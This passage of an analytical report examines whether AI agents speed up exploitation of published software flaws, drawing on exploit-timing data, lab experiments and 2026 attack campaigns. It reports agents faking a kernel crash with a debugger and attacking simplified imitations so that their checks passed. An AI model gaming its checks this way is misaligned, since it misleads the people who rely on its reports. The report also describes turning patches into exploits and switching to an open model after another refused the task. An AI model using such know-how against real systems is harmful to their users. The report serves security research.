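4. A second catalogue covers the same eleven but records only the day it listed each one. It listed the first five flaws 2, 3, 5, 12 and 40 days after disclosure and the sixth after 298 days, with the rest later still. The median is 298 days.

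The arithmetic is correct at every step. The biggest jump comes at the third step, when the slow flaws enter the sample. Truncation can undo that step. If the analyst with the true dates looks at the eleven flaws 130 days after publication, only the first five are visible and the mean is −7 days again.

The length of the wait also depends on when counting starts. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* reports an average delay of 15 days before a flaw reaches the US National Vulnerability Database, where the Clock starts counting. If the first five flaws had that delay, their mean wait would be −22 days, and the flaw attacked five days after its patch would count as a fourth zero-day. The delay can be far shorter, as it was for the BeyondTrust flaw of February 2026.

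### Where the measurements agree

All of the publishers that give the spread of waits find a large group of flaws that attackers exploit almost at once. The catalogues that include older flaws also show a group exploited much later. In VulnCheck's data for 2026, 30% of the flaws had been public for more than a year before anyone saw them exploited. A defender who plans around a single average, whether −7 days or 298, will be badly wrong about one of these groups.

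The averages from Google, Flashpoint, Rapid7 and VulnCheck all fell, but some are better evidence than others that attackers got faster. Google's is the best, because its series goes back to 2018 and truncation probably affects its cohorts in similar ways. The fall in Flashpoint's average could be due entirely to truncation, and the fall in VulnCheck's entirely to the smaller share of old flaws. Rapid7's average covers two years of listings by one agency.

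The publishers disagree about how large the zero-day share is and whether it is rising. Google's share rose to 70% for the flaws of 2023, while Flashpoint's figure for n-days implies a zero-day share below 20%. Between 2025 and 2026, VulnCheck's share fell and the Clock's rose. The publishers use different definitions and count different flaws, which can explain the different levels. How they group flaws can explain why VulnCheck's and the Clock's shares moved in opposite directions.

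The measurements also differ on whether early attacks have become more common. Rapid7's count of exploited severe flaws doubled between 2024 and 2025, while VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within 31 days went from 196 to 194. Both could be right if attackers turned from minor flaws to severe ones. VulnCheck found that in early 2026 attackers reached security tools, developer tools and device-management systems sooner than most other kinds of software. It suggested that these products attract attackers because they are widely used and because of the access they give. It did not publish comparable figures for earlier years, so we can't tell from its data whether attacks on these products have sped up.

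## How quickly can AI turn a published flaw into a working exploit?

In experiments from 2026, AI systems took from a few minutes to a few hours to write an exploit, and they succeeded on some flaws but not others. Making a program crash cost a few dollars per attempt, while taking control of one cost a few hundred dollars per success, and more when the program's usual defences were on. The researchers used test systems with flaws they had chosen, so the results show how fast AI can write an exploit, which is only part of the time that passes before an attack.

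### Why a patch gives the flaw away

Comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the patched flaw was and often what kind it was. If the new version rejects messages over a certain length, the old one presumably accepted them and shouldn't have. Thomas Dullien, a Zero Day Clock signatory, calls every patch "an exploit blueprint". Embrace The Red's *Given Enough Agents, All Bugs Become Shallow* notes that researchers take patches apart as soon as companies release them.

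The code change that fixes a flaw in open-source software is public, usually with a note from the programmer explaining it. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that note helps. Its AI system reproduced 56 of 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, when given the code change and the note, and 39 when given only the code change. A Linux fix often takes dozens of days to reach the versions that people run, such as Ubuntu and Android, so it tends to be public long before most users can install it.

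An advisory lists the product, the affected versions and the type of flaw, and some include a proof of concept. Advisories can also draw attention to other flaws. After disclosing a critical flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites, its developers had to announce more flaws in the same area. React (2025) explained that researchers search the neighbouring code for variants and ways around the first fix.

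### Which stages agents speed up

The experiments use agents, which are programs that let a language model run commands, read the results and choose the next step. To turn a patch into an exploit, an agent or a person has to read the change, find the cause of the flaw, set up a vulnerable copy of the program, and try inputs until one works. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, attributes the agents' skill at this to built-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force.

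People do this work much more slowly than AI agents. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project in which security specialists spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws, or about ten hours each. The agents of Pu and colleagues averaged 19 minutes per flaw, including failures. They were also much faster than fuzzing, an older automated method that runs a program on many varied inputs. On 85 of the 100 flaws from an earlier fuzzing study, the agents reproduced 67% and took 17 minutes per success. The fuzzing tool had reproduced 42% of the full 100 and took nearly 12 hours per success.

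Most of the gain seems to come from agents testing and correcting their attempts quickly. Pu and colleagues' successful runs needed about five attempts on average, and only about one in ten worked first time. Even when the agents failed, they could usually reach the relevant code, but they had more trouble finding the cause of the flaw. Of 13 persistent failures the researchers examined, eight came from a wrong or incomplete diagnosis. The agents also struggled with flaws that depend on two operations happening in exactly the wrong order, reproducing 7 of 24, compared with 49 of the other 76 flaws.

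Pu and colleagues set up the vulnerable kernels with an ordinary script, which spared their agents a difficult step. Ullah and colleagues had their agents do the setup. In a trial with 60 flaws, the best model for this step got only 32 of the vulnerable programs running, so the agents could not attempt exploits for nearly half of the flaws. The best models for the next step then produced valid exploits for 16 of the remaining 32.

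### From 15 flaws to 841

The Clock's essay cites as a milestone a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws. The set contained only 15 flaws, and GPT-4 exploited 13 of them using their public descriptions, according to *FORGE* (2026). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the open models of the time and the vulnerability scanners in the comparison exploited none. But the success rate depended heavily on the choice of flaws. On CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, the best result that *FORGE* reports was 13%.

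Ullah and colleagues tried a far larger and more varied set of flaws. Their system, CVE-GENIE, started from the CVE record, collected the source code, the patch and any linked advisories, rebuilt the vulnerable program and wrote an exploit. It then wrote a second program to check that the exploit worked. CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. In 110 cases the set-up failed, and in 198 the system ran out of time or money.

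"Reproducing" a flaw can mean much less than breaking into a computer. In the example that Ullah and colleagues describe in most detail, the advisory already contained a proof of concept, and the exploit made a text-processing library stop with an error. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three agents on 80 web flaws and found that they handled simple libraries well but consistently failed when the target had several connected parts and required a login.

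### From a crash to control

A crash proves that a flaw is real, but most attackers want to run their own commands on the machine, which is much harder. Pu and colleagues counted any genuine kernel crash as a success. Lee and Brumley (2026) point out that CyberGym, a widely used test set of 1,507 flaws, also counts a crash as a success. *ExploitBench*, their paper, examines how far agents get after the crash.

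Lee and Brumley tested AI agents on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the agents received a short description and the patch, and V8 had all its normal defences on. The eight publicly available models could often cause a crash, but only one of them, GPT-5.5, managed to run its own code, and on only one flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners, did it on 18 of the 41.

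*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Academic researchers designed the test, with feedback from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The agents did not get the patch, but they got an input that triggers the flaw, so the first part of the work was already done. They had two hours and one attempt per flaw, with the main defences off. Mythos Preview took control through the intended flaw in 157 cases, GPT-5.5 in 120 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 15. Successful runs averaged 55 minutes for Mythos Preview and 50 for GPT-5.5.

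When Wang and colleagues raised the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview, the stronger model, was still adding successes well after two hours.

They then repeated the successful cases with standard defences enabled, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses. Mythos Preview's 157 successes fell to 45, and GPT-5.5's 120 fell to 21.

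| Experiment | Flaws | What the agent started with | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues | 841, in many kinds of software | CVE record and linked material | Triggering the flaw | 51% |
| Pu and colleagues | 100, in the Linux kernel | Patch and note | Crash | 56% |
| Wang and colleagues, defences off | 898, mixed | Description and triggering input | Taking control | 17% |
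| Wang and colleagues, defences on | The same 898 | Description and triggering input | Taking control | 5% |
| Lee and Brumley, defences on | 41, in V8 | Description and patch | Taking control | 44% |

Mythos Preview had the best result in each of the last three rows. Its 44% in the last row looks inconsistent with Wang and colleagues' results, where it exploited only 9% of the V8 flaws (17 of 185) with defences on. The patch may explain part of the difference, since only Lee and Brumley provided it. The choice of flaws probably matters too, because many of Wang and colleagues' V8 flaws came from automated testing, which often finds crashes that are hard or impossible to exploit.

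Gaining control also cost more than the average successful run suggests. GPT-5.5's successful runs cost about $23 each, but an attacker has to pay for the failures as well. Its 898 attempts cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 for each of the 120 exploits. Counting only the 21 that worked with defences on, the cost was almost $1,500 each. That is still cheap for an exploit against a valuable target, but too much to spend casually on every new flaw.

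### Safety filters and open models

Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the companies' safety filters off. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and the filters stopped 88% of the runs before the agent took any action. Such filters don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

In May 2026 open-weight models seemed far behind. GLM-5.1 exploited four of Wang and colleagues' 898 flaws, and none of the four was in V8 or the kernel. Its successor, GLM 5.3, came out in August. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the US standards institute NIST and two universities, describes Anthropic's comparison of GLM 5.3 with Mythos Preview on flaws in browser engines. GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference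 small enough to be chance. Anthropic had made Mythos Preview available to its partners only four months earlier.

Government testers reached a similar estimate of the gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put GLM 5.3 about four months behind the best American models, according to Lbath and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models usually lag by four to seven months.

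Mythos Preview could use patches to write exploits for browser engines within hours, and GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only what was public on each release date. These two demonstrations come closest to the scenario in the Clock's forecast, in which an attacker starts as soon as the fix appears.

### Does attack have the cheaper check?

Sergej Epp, who started the Clock, gives a general reason why AI should favour attackers: "AI capability scales with the cheapness of verification. Offense has the cheapest verifier." An attacker can run an exploit against a test copy of a program and see at once whether it works. An agent that fails nine times out of ten is still useful, because failed attempts use few resources and nobody has to review them by hand. Many other tasks lack such a check. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that fact-checking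 an essay, for instance, can take longer than writing it.

Easy checks help only if further attempts eventually succeed, and Pu and colleagues' repeated runs show that new successes can soon stop. Their system reproduced 56 flaws in the first run and 52 in the second, for a total of 63 different flaws. A third attempt at the remaining flaws added one more, and further attempts added none. If every flaw had been equally hard, three runs should have reproduced about 90, but some flaws were beyond the agents however often they tried.

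The check can also go wrong. In four of Pu and colleagues' cases, the agents faked a crash by using a debugging tool to alter the running kernel. Ullah and colleagues found that some agents, when they couldn't install the vulnerable program, built a simplified imitation and attacked that. Both teams had to add safeguards. An attacker would discover the problem on the first real target and risk alerting its owner.

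The test was stricter than a real attack in one respect, because an attacker can use any flaw that works. Wang and colleagues rejected any exploit that relied on a different flaw from the one they had assigned, which excluded 69 of the 226 cases in which Mythos Preview took control.

Defenders can also check their work when they patch a published flaw. The vendor can run the exploit against the patched program to see whether the flaw is closed, then run the program's usual tests to see whether anything else has broken. This takes about as little effort as the attacker's check. *The verification asymmetry* (Saghir, 2026) argues that an attacker needs only one example to show that a flaw exists, while a defender would have to show that none remain, which nobody can do. That is true of making software secure in general, but checking a patch for one known flaw is a much narrower task.

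Testing a patch is less conclusive, though, because the patch may block the one exploit the vendor tried and leave another route open. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. They also cite a test in which a language model judged whether fixes were correct and agreed with a careful human reader in 85% of cases.

AI systems have nevertheless become good at writing patches. Lbath and colleagues estimate that agents could find and confirm flaws as accurately as an expert and without human help by August 2025, and could patch them to that standard by about September 2026. The year's gap may partly reflect how rarely developers publish the accuracy of their patches. The best figure comes from OpenAI, which reports that only 0.53% of the fixes from its partners' patching system had to be withdrawn. That rate is encouraging,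 but it would not include incomplete fixes that nobody had noticed yet.

Epp's argument is therefore strongest for flaws that nobody has found yet. By the time a flaw is published, the vendor has usually written and tested a patch, and defenders still have to install it. Easy checking helps less at that stage, because most of the delay comes from organisations and their schedules. Some old software can't be reliably patched, and Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects attackers to concentrate on it if AI makes its flaws easy to find.

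### Thirty minutes, and a rumour

Two individual cases from 2026 attracted more attention than most of the experiments. In May, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, used a language model to turn a React patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes, as The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reported. The exploit could make an application stop working but not take it over, a limit the article doesn't mention. Anand tried it on a test application on his own computer.

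Davidson (2025), who found a far more dangerous React flaw, reports in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that a genuine proof of concept began to circulate about 30 hours after the flaw became public on 3 December 2025. That figure is the time until someone shared working code, and others may have had it privately much earlier. Anand's figure is the time one expert spent working on an easier problem. Because of these differences, we can't conclude that AI made the work sixty times faster in the months between.

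The programmer Schneier quoted, whose agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, was Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. Willison (2026) reported in August that Madhavapeddy had switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, when Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task. But Madhavapeddy knew there was a flaw to find and could recognise it when his agents found it. An outsider who hears a rumour may put the same effort into looking for a flaw that doesn't exist.

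Even so, the case shows that the starting point for an exploit can come before both the patch and the CVE record. Willison also quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, who says GitHub used to assign CVE identifiers to the project's flaws in two or three days but was taking three to four weeks by August. The maintainer now releases fixes while the identifier is still pending, so the Clock could record attacks on patched flaws as zero-days.

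Two of the Clock's signatories make stronger claims about speed. Niv Hoffman, who created the exploit-writing system MOAK, says that anyone can now turn flaws into weapons "in minutes" with public AI models. Efi Weiss, an independent researcher, says his work proved that AI exploitation of CVEs is "near-instant". Neither statement includes a sample size or a success rate, so they can't be compared with the experiments above.

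### What a laboratory success leaves out

The agents in these tests had a vulnerable copy of the target that they could crash and restart without limit. A real attacker may not know which version a company runs or which settings it uses. This matters especially for the Linux kernel, where Wang and colleagues note that a different version or setting can require a different exploit. Their test also required only one success, whereas an attacker with a thousand targets needs an exploit that works most of the time.

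Even a reliable exploit may be only part of an attack. Code that runs inside V8 is still inside Chrome's outer sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and the attacker generally needs another flaw to get out. Business software reachable from the internet often has no comparable barrier, which is one reason a flaw like BeyondTrust's can be much more useful to an attacker than a flaw in a browser engine.

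Attackers use very few published flaws. Most go unused because they give an attacker little of value or because few targets have them, and cost alone doesn't explain the low number. Lbath and colleagues counted 16,949 new CVE records in October 2026, and trying to reproduce all of them at CVE-GENIE's price would cost about $47,000. Any organised criminal group could afford that, though many of the flaws are in closed software that the system couldn't rebuild.

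d'Antoine (2026), who heads the security company Margin Research, similarly writes in *Introducing the Half-Day* that the surge in CVEs doesn't produce a matching rise in exploits that are useful in operations. But she expects AI to change how buyers of exploits behave. When AI tools are searching the same popular software, a secret exploit is likely to lose its value soon, so its owner has a reason to use it quickly. That could shorten the time to exploit even if writing the exploit took as long as before.

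### Fake exploits and the public record

AI has also added a lot of broken code to public archives. VulnCheck's staff check exploits before adding them to the company's database, XDB. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that they had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. The share of GitHub exploit projects they accepted fell from about 51% to about 45% in 2026.

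The most common reason for rejection was that a project contained no exploit. Some were empty placeholders and others were summaries, often AI-written and full of emojis. The second most common reason was fake, AI-generated code that didn't do what its author claimed. Peterson says such fakes now commonly appear after a prominent flaw becomes public. He warns that many commercial security products treat any GitHub project as a sign of risk without checking it.

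The Clock's first method had the same weakness because it used GitHub dates, so an empty project could have produced a misleadingly short time to exploit. The Clock now takes its exploit-code dates from XDB, which leaves out the fakes VulnCheck has recognised.

Lbath and colleagues found that the median delay from CVE record to first public exploit code was five days in 2026, compared with one or two days in each year from 2020 to 2025. If AI had greatly sped up public exploit writing, the delay should have become shorter. Attackers and researchers may be keeping more of their exploits private, and many of the additional flaws published in 2026 may not interest anyone enough to write code quickly. Fake exploits are unlikely to explain the longer delay, because the sources include GitHub, where a fake posted within hours of disclosure would make the delay look shorter.

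## Are attackers using AI to strike sooner?

Some attackers are using AI to strike sooner, but the clearest evidence dates from the second half of 2026, after the Zero Day Clock had reported that the time to exploit a flaw had fallen from about a year to a day. Most of that fall came before language models could write useful exploits, so AI cannot explain it. Since August 2026, investigators have repeatedly found attackers using AI agents in real break-ins. The agents helped the attackers reach more victims in less time, but there is little evidence that they made the first attack on a new flaw come sooner.

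### The test of dates

In the Clock's table from May 2026, the median time to exploit fell from 771 days for flaws from 2018 to 5.3 days for flaws from 2023. At least half of the exploited 2023 flaws therefore had their first recorded exploitation within six days of publication, nearly always before 2024. The first example of AI writing an exploit on the Clock's timeline dates from 2024, too late to have caused this drop.

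The May headline used the trimmed mean, and AI could explain more of the fall in that measure. The trimmed mean fell by 302 days between the flaws of 2021 and those of 2026, with 59% of the fall occurring by the 2023 cohort and 94% by the 2025 cohort. Google's subsidiary Mandiant wrote in March 2026 that it did not regard AI as the direct cause of breaches in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Attackers may still have had help from chatbots that year, since Mandiant ruled out AI only as the direct cause. The last 6% of the fall, between the 2025 and 2026 cohorts, is about 19 days, and right truncation alone can produce a larger drop.

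Google's averages, which truncation probably distorts less, had also done most of their falling by 2023.

### Causes older than AI

Several other developments could have made attackers faster. Internet-wide scanning lets attackers list the reachable copies of a product, so they can strike as soon as they have a working exploit. Public exploit code, which often appears within days, saves them from writing their own. Ransomware gangs can make money from almost any organisation they break into, so they have a reason to use a new flaw widely before customers patch it.

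React2Shell, a flaw in React disclosed in December 2025, shows how fast established groups can attack. Amazon saw attack attempts from infrastructure linked to two Chinese groups, Earth Lamia and Jackpot Panda, within hours of disclosure, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025). Two days after disclosure, the Shadowserver Foundation counted 77,664 internet addresses with the flaw, and an attacker with a scanner could have found most of the same addresses. The *Weekly Recap* doesn't mention any use of AI in these attacks, though by then the attackers could have used it unnoticed.

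Attackers also favour firewalls and other devices at the edge of a company's network, which can be reached from the internet and give access to the systems behind them. Fortinet, SonicWall, Cisco and WatchGuard all reported attacks on their products within about a week that December, according to a later edition of The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025). But edge devices accounted for only about 14% of exploited flaws in 2026 in both Google's and VulnCheck's data, too small a share to explain such a large fall in the median.

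Scanning and public exploit code existed well before 2018, so they can explain the decline in time to exploit only if attackers came to rely on them more. Better tracking is the explanation with the best-documented timing, since CISA opened its catalogue midway through the decline.

### Google's count for 2025 and 2026

For the period when AI could have mattered, Google has counted exploited flaws in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. The totals and the zero-day rates below are those that Help Net Security reports, and the other rates follow from them:

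| | 2025 | January–August 2026 | Per month in 2025 | Per month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exploited flaws | 127 | 141 | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| High-risk flaws | 28 | 75 | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| All other flaws | 99 | 66 | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| Zero-days | about 96 | about 88 | 8 | 11 |

Attackers exploited two thirds more flaws a month in 2026 than in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports growth of almost 100%, which fits a comparison of January with August 2026.

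All of the increase came from flaws that Google rates as high risk. Their number quadrupled, while attackers used other flaws at the same rate as before. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the study's three authors, explains in an article for The Record that exploiting a high-risk flaw has a notable, direct effect on security, usually works reliably and can typically be done on a wide scale (Greig 2026, *Google*). Attackers have good reason to use such flaws whether or not they have AI.

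Google attributes most of the growth to n-days. If its totals include the zero-days, n-days rose from about 2.6 to 6.6 a month and account for only four of the seven additional flaws. The rise in zero-days depends heavily on August 2026, when there were 22, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The other seven months averaged about nine. Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*, so there was no steady rise before 2026.

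The zero-day share in these figures fell from roughly three quarters in 2025 to 62% in 2026, but in the Clock's table it rose.

Google's analysts are cautious about what caused the growth in n-days, writing only that "it is possible" that attackers find AI tools an easier or more efficient way to compare product versions and study patches, announcements and proofs of concept. Elsewhere in the study, they state that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation. The counts support only the cautious wording, because they record which flaws attackers used, not how anyone wrote the exploits. Google also saw attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so the counts are small enough that a few busy groups could change the trend.

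### Do attackers use the flaws that AI finds?

Researchers and software companies also use AI to find flaws, and some commentators feared that attackers would exploit those flaws in bulk. By mid-2026, attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Garrity calculates a general rate of 1.4% in *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*.

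The two rates are less comparable than they look. Garrity gets 1.4% by dividing all 495 flaws first seen exploited in the half-year by the number of new CVE records, about 35,000, but many of those 495 flaws were years old. Only about 200 flaws published in that half-year, roughly 0.6% of the new records, had been exploited within 31 days. By that measure, attackers may have used AI-found flaws about twice as often as other new flaws. But the 1,061 AI-found flaws may include some older ones that attackers had longer to exploit, and 14 cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

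A higher rate would not be surprising. Of the flaws Google identified as probably found by AI, it rated 39% as low risk, compared with 69% of the rest. Help Net Security reports that half of the AI-found flaws let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google's analysts think this is mainly because researchers often point their AI agents at infrastructure and other sensitive software.

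Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a large AI search for software flaws, had produced more than 23,000 findings. Only 126 had become published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, we would expect about two, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. Most AI findings also had no patch yet for attackers to study. Garrity tracked 1,611 findings with a 90-day disclosure deadline, and vendors had released patches for 27 of them by 21 July.

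These counts are evidence against a large number of attacks on AI-found flaws, at least up to the summer. They don't show whether the attackers who exploited the 14 flaws used AI themselves.

### What investigators saw

Individual cases provide better evidence on that point. In the table, "observed" means investigators had records from the attackers' servers or tools, "inferred" means they relied on the style of the attack, and "assumed" means no one has reported evidence specific to the case.

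| Case | First known attacks | Attackers' use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail, spring 2026 | Within days of disclosure | Assumed |
| Dirty Frag, spring 2026 | Within 24 hours | Assumed |
| PaperCut, August 2026 | Before disclosure | Observed in a later campaign |
| exploit_agent, reported in November 2026 | Not known | Observed |
| OpenEMR, November 2026 | Within 24 hours of CVE assignment | Inferred, as a possibility |

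Copy Fail is a Linux flaw that the team Xint Code found with a one-hour AI scan and published in late April. A very short script can use it to take full control of nearly any version of Linux since 2017, and The Decoder reports that Iranian attackers were using it within days to hijack servers. The attackers had no obvious need for AI, because an exploit this simple is easy to copy. In this case, AI shortened the search for the flaw, which ended before the Clock would start counting.

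A week later the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, also in Linux. Kim had agreed with Linux distributors to keep the details secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, others who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. If AI makes such independent discoveries common, attacks will start earlier relative to the patch even when the attackers don't use AI. In April, Himanshu Anand, the Cloudflare analyst who cites both cases, was the eleventh person in six weeks to report one particular flaw to an online store.

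OpenEMR is a free program for keeping medical records. On 8 November 2026, VulnCheck published a batch of identifiers for flaws in it and put vulnerable copies on decoy servers in seven countries. The first attacks came the next day. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, counts 1,053 attacks by 27 November, from only 12 internet addresses. He writes that the attackers used "purpose-built (or AI-built)" tools, which leaves open whether AI was involved. The attackers' speed doesn't settle the question either, since React2Shell also came under attack within hours. VulnCheck added the attacked flaws to its catalogue, the Clock's main source. A few attackers' interest in one program can therefore add five waits of about a day to the Clock's data.

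The evidence from attacks on PaperCut, the print-management software, is much firmer. GreyNoise found that the attacker had run agents on OpenAI's Codex software with a DeepSeek model. The agents compromised at least 440 servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries, including 11 organisations in 26 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026). But this campaign began four days after disclosure, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026) reports that PaperCut had learned of the flaws from attacks already under way. The flaws were therefore already zero-days, and the AI campaign had no effect on their time to exploit.

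The case closest to the Clock's scenario is exploit_agent, a program that compared popular web applications before and after a patch, worked out the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it without a person's approval. In early September, Google had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines", according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By 17 November, Google's analysts had found one, exploit_agent, on a server left open to the internet.

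The same server held data stolen from victims. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google does not establish that one of the program's exploits caused the theft, or disclose how many organisations it affected. A comment in the attacker's files called it a "pilot". The discovery proves that at least one attacker had automated the whole path from patch to attack, but not that the attacks worked often or came before anyone else's. AI-written exploits still often fail. After patches for two PHP flaws came out on 21 October, hundreds of non-working proofs of concept appeared online.

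### The British and American warnings

Government agencies have also observed attackers using AI, mostly through free programs that let a language model plan and carry out a break-in. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about one of these programs, ARTEX. Analysts had examined copies under attackers' control, and Amazon's decoys had recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. This can't be compared with the Clock's figure because it is the length of the break-in, which can start years after the flaw is disclosed.

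Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 24 November that AI-driven attacks had risen since September. It based this on reported incidents, so the AI use is again observed. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers' tools tried weak passwords and abused poorly protected connections between programs. They didn't use new flaws, or even known, unpatched ones. Such attacks don't involve a CVE, so they never enter the Clock's data. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that the attackers relied on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to other models.

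On 30 November, CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" but did not give a number. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes a CISA statement saying that the tools do not change "the vulnerabilities they target" but let attackers work faster and against more organisations.

On 5 December the FBI described hacking campaigns since at least October in which AI tools carried out much of the attack. Evidence about particular victims is weaker, and AI use in the two break-ins described here is inferred. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that officials suspect hackers affiliated with China used ARTEX to get into an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database, but that the agencies have not publicly confirmed the Chinese role.

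John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to IT Pro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. He may well be right, but a general assumption isn't evidence that AI sped up any particular attack.

### Earlier attacks or more attacks?

There is a reasonable case that AI has already made first attacks come sooner. In laboratory tests, agents wrote working exploits within hours, and exploit_agent shows that criminals have put this method into practice. Google's n-day count more than doubled. Attackers rarely reveal their methods, so investigators probably miss most of their use of AI.

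Still, the evidence up to mid-2026 better fits a small, recent effect. VulnCheck counted about as many flaws attacked within a month of publication in the first half of 2026 as in earlier half-years, although attackers had far more new flaws to choose from. If AI had made early exploitation much easier, the number of flaws attacked that early should have grown. Google's rising count could reflect a move towards more serious flaws. The strongest observations of AI use date from August 2026 or later, too late to have affected VulnCheck's count for the first half of the year or the Clock's May headline.

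AI could also do a lot of harm without changing the time to exploit, which ends with the first attack anywhere. It is the same whether a campaign reaches ten organisations or 395. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and focused on valuable targets, whereas agents can examine everyone, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). In an earlier forecast, the NCSC also expected AI to increase the volume of attacks on unpatched systems by 2027. Such attacks could even raise the Clock's averages. If agents make it worthwhile to attack a neglected flaw from 2021 for the first time in 2026, that flaw enters the data with a wait of about five years.

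### Evidence that would settle it

The simplest test is to repeat VulnCheck's comparison for flaws published after July 2026 and to divide the first month into days and weeks. With about 200 early attacks in each half-year, a rise from 50% to 60% in the share within the first week would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that nearly matched Mythos Preview on browser exploits, came out in August. If such models are speeding up attackers, the change should appear among flaws published after that.

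Timing alone would not show that AI caused the shorter wait, because better tracking or busier ransomware gangs could also explain it. Comparing kinds of software would help, because AI has most to work with when the code change is public. If AI is the cause, the wait should shrink more for open-source web applications than for closed products such as firewalls. Better tracking could affect the figures for both, so analysts would have to choose products that the same decoys had covered throughout. The difference might also be modest, since AI agents can reverse-engineer closed programs too.

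Attackers' own records would be more direct evidence. A server like the one Google found may record when an agent read a patch, finished an exploit and launched it. Investigators could compare those times with the earliest attack others observed on the same flaw. If the agents regularly attacked first, and sooner than people used to, AI would be shortening the time to exploit. If they usually attacked after others, as in the PaperCut campaign, AI would mainly be increasing the number of victims.

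Decoys could collect the same evidence on a larger scale. Ireland's cybersecurity centre expects current AI tools to run into decoys often, because the tools favour speed over stealth. Google expects the tools to become stealthier, so this evidence may be easier to collect now than in a year or two.

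## How fast do defenders patch, and what does a shorter gap cost them?

Most organisations patch so slowly that a drop in the time to exploit from five days to one makes little difference to them. In Verizon's 2026 breach report, the median time to fix a flaw completely was 43 days. An organisation that patches 43 days after disclosure is exposed for 38 days if attacks begin on day five, and for 42 days if they begin on day one. The change matters much more to organisations that patch within a few days, as US federal agencies now have to do for the most dangerous flaws.

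### Counting the days of exposure

An organisation is exposed from the first attack on a flaw until it installs the patch. With both days counted from disclosure:

*exposure = max(0, day patched − day first exploited)*

If the organisation patches before the first attack, the subtraction gives a negative number and the exposure is zero.

| Attacks begin on | Exposure if patched on day 43 | Exposure if patched on day 3 |
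|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | 0 days | 0 days |
| Day 30 | 13 days | 0 days |
| Day 5 | 38 days | 0 days |
| Day 1 | 42 days | 2 days |

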